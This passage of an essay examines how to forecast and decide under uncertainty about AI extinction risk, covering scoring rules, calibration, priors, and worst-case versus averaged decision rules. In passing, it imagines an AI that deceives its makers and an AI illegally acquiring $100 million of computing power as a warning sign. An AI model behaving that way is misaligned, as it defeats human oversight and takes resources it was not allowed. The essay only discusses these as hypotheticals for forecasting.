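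$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{4} \text{ by the logarithmic score}, \qquad \frac{\epsilon^3}{3} \text{ by the Brier score}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first is 0.000025, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.5. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, which is roughly a hundred million. For the Brier score it grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, which is roughly a trillion. Including the constants raises these to about two billion and two trillion.

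The result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same ones, they get identical scores whenever the true chance is above 1%, so most of the luck cancels out. F then needs only about 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if every event has a chance below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. The rule of three gives a simpler test. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the 1% was probably too high.

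In practice, though, nobody has a forecasting record of this kind that bears on extinction. It would take about 30,000 independent events to show that a forecaster's estimates of 1 in 10,000 were far too high, and those events would have to resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the forecaster's skill to carry over.

The usual scores also give forecasters little reason to get good at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. The table gives the average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better.

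| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare-event questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is somewhat better at coin-flip questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Someone who could foresee every rare disaster would lose to someone with a modest talent for close elections.

Calibration can also mislead us about how useful a forecast is. Suppose 100 cardinals are choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecast that gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecast gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the favourites wins. The second forecast is much more useful, but it looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won when their 10% probabilities implied one in ten.

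Mistakes in recording outcomes make this problem worse. Paleka and colleagues show that when some answers are wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. An event with a true chance of 0.1% is then recorded as having happened in about 1.1% of cases, so G's 1% scores better than F's correct 0.1%. Paleka's team had used an automated system to find the answers to questions, and it got 1% to 5% of them wrong.

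Forecasts of how bad an event will be have a similar weakness. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, cites a 2019 proof that for any such forecast there is another with almost the same expected score but a different pattern of extreme outcomes. For example, two forecasts of deaths in the next war could score almost equally well but give different probabilities for the largest wars. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) draws on a recent forecasting competition to argue that even accurate forecasts can lead to poor decisions if the score doesn't match what the decision-maker needs.

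Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of their range. They add in a note that scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean of their estimates, while the median may be closer to what people believe. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 0.34%. But the mean determines the expected loss, so it isn't an exaggeration here, and a government choosing a policy by expected loss would want it.

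Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who makes the forecasts seems stronger. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. People at a company that makes money from AI could instead have reasons to underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out such reasons because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

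### What quiet years can show

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a forecaster with perfect logic and unlimited computing power couldn't arrive at a single justified probability of catastrophe from AI.

In the essay, a probability is "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework would converge on it, given the evidence. The chance of an enormous asteroid impact qualifies, since routine observations keep improving everyone's estimates of the orbits. But another year without an AI catastrophe is about as likely under a theory in which AI eventually kills everyone as under one in which it never does. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the posterior odds stay about equal to the prior odds.

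The prior odds depend on the framework. In the essay, simpler theories get higher priors, and a theory's prior halves with every extra bit it takes to write down. The number of bits depends on the language. One language might have a short expression for an AI that deceives its makers, while another might have one for institutions that adapt in time. If a theory is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language and ten bits longer in the other, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour in the first language and about 1,000 to 1 against it in the second.

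Even a much smaller difference matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if the dangerous theories are right and 0.1% if the safe ones are. Someone who gives the dangerous theories a 90% probability will put the total risk at about 45%, while someone who gives them 10% will put it at about 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 won't change either estimate.

This works only if both groups of theories predict the same quiet years. Suppose the dangerous theory gives catastrophe a 5% chance every year and the safe one gives it 0.1%. Twenty quiet years then have a probability of 36% under the first and 98% under the second, a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 in favour of the safe theory. Quiet years therefore count against the dangerous theory unless it puts the danger later, for example after AI has surpassed people at most things. Many worried people think that, so quiet years before then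 shouldn't reassure them much. But the essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change the priors. That would require a theory whose predicted catastrophe could keep being postponed without the theory becoming any less likely.

The theories may also imply different chances of warning signs. Suppose the chance of an alarming incident in any year is 20% if the dangerous theory is right and 2% if the safe one is. Five years without an incident would favour the safe theory by a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. A year with one would favour the dangerous theory by a ratio of 10, raising the 5% forecast to 26% and the 45% forecast to 49%, and narrowing the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 23.

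*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* accepts this and recommends it as the way out. Rival groups should agree beforehand on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each event should move their estimates. Without that second agreement, the same news can move people's estimates in opposite directions. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and another that governments will now take notice and regulate it in time. The sceptic Gus and the concerned participant Ume disagreed in much the same way about tests for dangerous abilities.

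Mixed reactions like these can delay agreement for a long time. Suppose ten pieces of evidence would close a gap if every piece narrowed it. If 45% of the pieces widen the gap by the same amount instead, closing it takes 100 pieces on average. If most of them widen it, the two sides will probably never agree.

However, opposite reactions often rest on further predictions. Someone who expects governments to start taking the risk seriously, for example, can be proved wrong within a few years. The rival theories also depend on claims about algorithms, economies and politics that researchers can study today. The argument therefore seems right about theories that disagree only about the catastrophe itself, but it doesn't show that the real disagreement about AI is that narrow.

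The essay also discusses how to define the event. People often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody could confirm that a loss was permanent, because recovery might always come later. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming a date and a threshold, as Rosenberg and colleagues did. Two people who choose different thresholds are forecasting different events, so they shouldn't expect their probabilities to match.

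### Why people give a number anyway

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. If only the average outcome matters, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 1%. A government that refuses to state a probability and doesn't buy the precaution has acted as if the chance were below 1%. It may have other reasons, such as an objection to who would pay. But if its reason is that the risk is too speculative, it has used a low probability without stating it.

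Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues for giving such an event a single probability. His first argument is that numbers are clearer than words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. Numbers make the difference clear. They also help a space agency that would make different plans at 5% and at 25%.

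Alexander also rejects the idea that giving a number implies more knowledge than one has. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. So does a coin that you suspect is biased, if you have no idea which way. The 50% describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. A plain "no" can also rest on different amounts of evidence. Someone may say that vaccines don't cause autism because dozens of good studies have found that they don't, and that drinking monkey blood doesn't cause autism because nobody has ever suggested that it does.

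The two coins behave differently as more evidence arrives. After five heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads next. For the coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule gives 6/7, or about 86%, if you initially thought every possible bias equally likely. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know whether their 50% would change with new evidence, though a Bayesian can describe the difference with a full probability distribution over the possible biases.

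Alexander's third argument is that good forecasters' numbers are useful. If Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached, that number is more useful than 38%, because things they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who guessed. Alexander says anyone who objects to calling these numbers probabilities may call them "shmrobabilities", provided they use them in the same way. This is a good argument for giving a probability to impeachment. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to extinction, because nobody can check how often humanity dies out when Samotsvety gives that outcome a very low probability.

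Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly. He adds that someone who knows nothing should say 50%, and that most people find this absurd because they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability* objects strongly to the 50%. The objection is reasonable because the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities, as it did for a nuclear exchange. But Alexander doesn't need the 50% to argue that people who know something should give the probability they reach.

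*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, replies to a different critic. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and his colleagues had called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". They argued that it couldn't handle quantities where a single extreme case can outweigh everything else, such as deaths in wars, and that society should instead take precautions against systemic risks.

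In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer than those in the tournament. Nobody knows how quickly. But they argue that precaution can't replace probability, because people can tell a worst-case story about almost anything, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Unless anyone who tells such a story can veto the technology, someone has to judge which stories are too improbable to act on.

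The accuracy of a forecast is separate from the choice of when to sound the alarm. In one illustration, someone who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases if they rely on superforecasters, and in 67% if they rely on ordinary forecasters. Better forecasts improve the trade-off, but policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

A low probability has to be justified too. Narayanan and Kapoor begin by noting that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which also lack a reference class and a theory. Probably everyone agrees that the risk is small, which is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. A reader commenting on their essay similarly complains that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is odd to be confident that restricting AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule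 about the burden of proof doesn't make an estimate of 0.01% better supported than one of 10%.

Stating a number also lets other people hold the forecaster to it. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. A summary posted with the piece, which is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions keeping track of who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, but they and Hickman disagree about whether forecasting these well gives anyone authority on extinction.

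### Deciding with a range

Someone who finds any single number arbitrary can use a range instead, which is called an imprecise probability. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 0.1% to 5% for the loss of 100 units. If $p$ is the probability, the precaution saves $100p$ on average and costs 1, so the net benefit is

$$100p - 1$$

The precaution saves 0.1 on average if the event's probability is 0.1%, which makes it poor value, but 5 if the probability is 5%, which makes it very good value. The range doesn't settle the choice, so the planner needs another rule.

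| Rule | What the planner compares with the cost of 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the worst case in the range | An expected loss of 5 | Buy |
| Average the two ends equally | An expected loss of 2.55 | Buy |
| Take the geometric mean of the two ends | An expected loss of 0.71 | Don't buy |
| Buy only if the whole range supports it | An expected loss of 0.1 | Don't buy |

The worst-case rule appeals to people who think some losses are too terrible to gamble on. But it uses only the top of the range, so the planner would make the same choice if the range ran from one in a billion to 1.1%. Anyone who can get the top raised above 1% can get the precaution bought, which is the veto that Tetlock and colleagues worry about. And if the precaution itself might cause the same loss, with a chance anywhere from 0 to 6%, its worst case is a cost of 7, and under the rule the planner should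 do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restricting AI might increase the risk.

Averaging uses the whole range, but someone has to choose the weights. The planner should buy if the top of the range gets more than about 18% of the weight. An equally weighted average therefore favors buying, while the geometric mean favors not buying, although both treat the two ends alike. Averaging also turns the range back into a single probability, and a critic can ask why the planner chose those weights.

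The planner could also pay for information before deciding. Suppose a study would show whether the probability is 0.1% or 5%, and the planner thinks the two equally likely. Without the study, the best choice is to buy the precaution for 1. With it, the planner pays 1 if the probability is 5% and accepts an expected loss of 0.1 if it is 0.1%. These average 0.55, so the study is worth up to 0.45. If a tenth of the danger would come before the results, waiting would add 0.25 to the expected loss on average, and the study would be worth only 0.20.

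This calculation also needed weights. A planner who follows the worst-case rule wouldn't pay anything for the study, because in the worst case the result is 5% and the planner has to buy the precaution anyway. For an unprecedented event, there may also be no study that can distinguish 0.1% from 5%. Agreed warning signs would help because they give researchers something to look for.

Taking only the precautions that are justified at every probability in the range is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A precaution that cost 0.05 would qualify because it is worth taking even at a probability of 0.1%. But cheap precautions may not prevent much. One that removes a fiftieth of a 5% risk leaves a risk of 4.9%, and one commenter asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

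There is also a general argument that people who use ranges will miss sure gains. Suppose someone offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 100 if an event happens, and another that pays 1.20 now but costs 100 if the event happens. Taking both earns 0.20 whatever happens. A person with a range of 0.1% to 5% who accepts only bets that look good across the whole range will refuse each one separately. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one. A defender of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the bets together, but a person can do this only if they know the second offer is coming.

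A practical advantage of a range is that it shows how much evidence would settle whether to buy the precaution. If new evidence cut the odds of the event by a factor of ten, the range would fall to between 0.01% and 0.52%, and nobody whose estimate lay within it would buy the precaution. Equally strong evidence for the event would raise the range to between 0.99% and about 34%, and almost everybody would buy it. But the range has to exclude some probabilities to begin with, because a range of 0 to 100% stays the same after any amount of ordinary evidence.

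Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than optimise around a probability, just as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They also want concrete triggers for reconsidering, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. This is a sensible way to avoid committing to 0.1% or 5% too early. Choosing the scenarios still requires a rough judgement of probability, since they have to be plausible and no government can prepare for every imaginable disaster.
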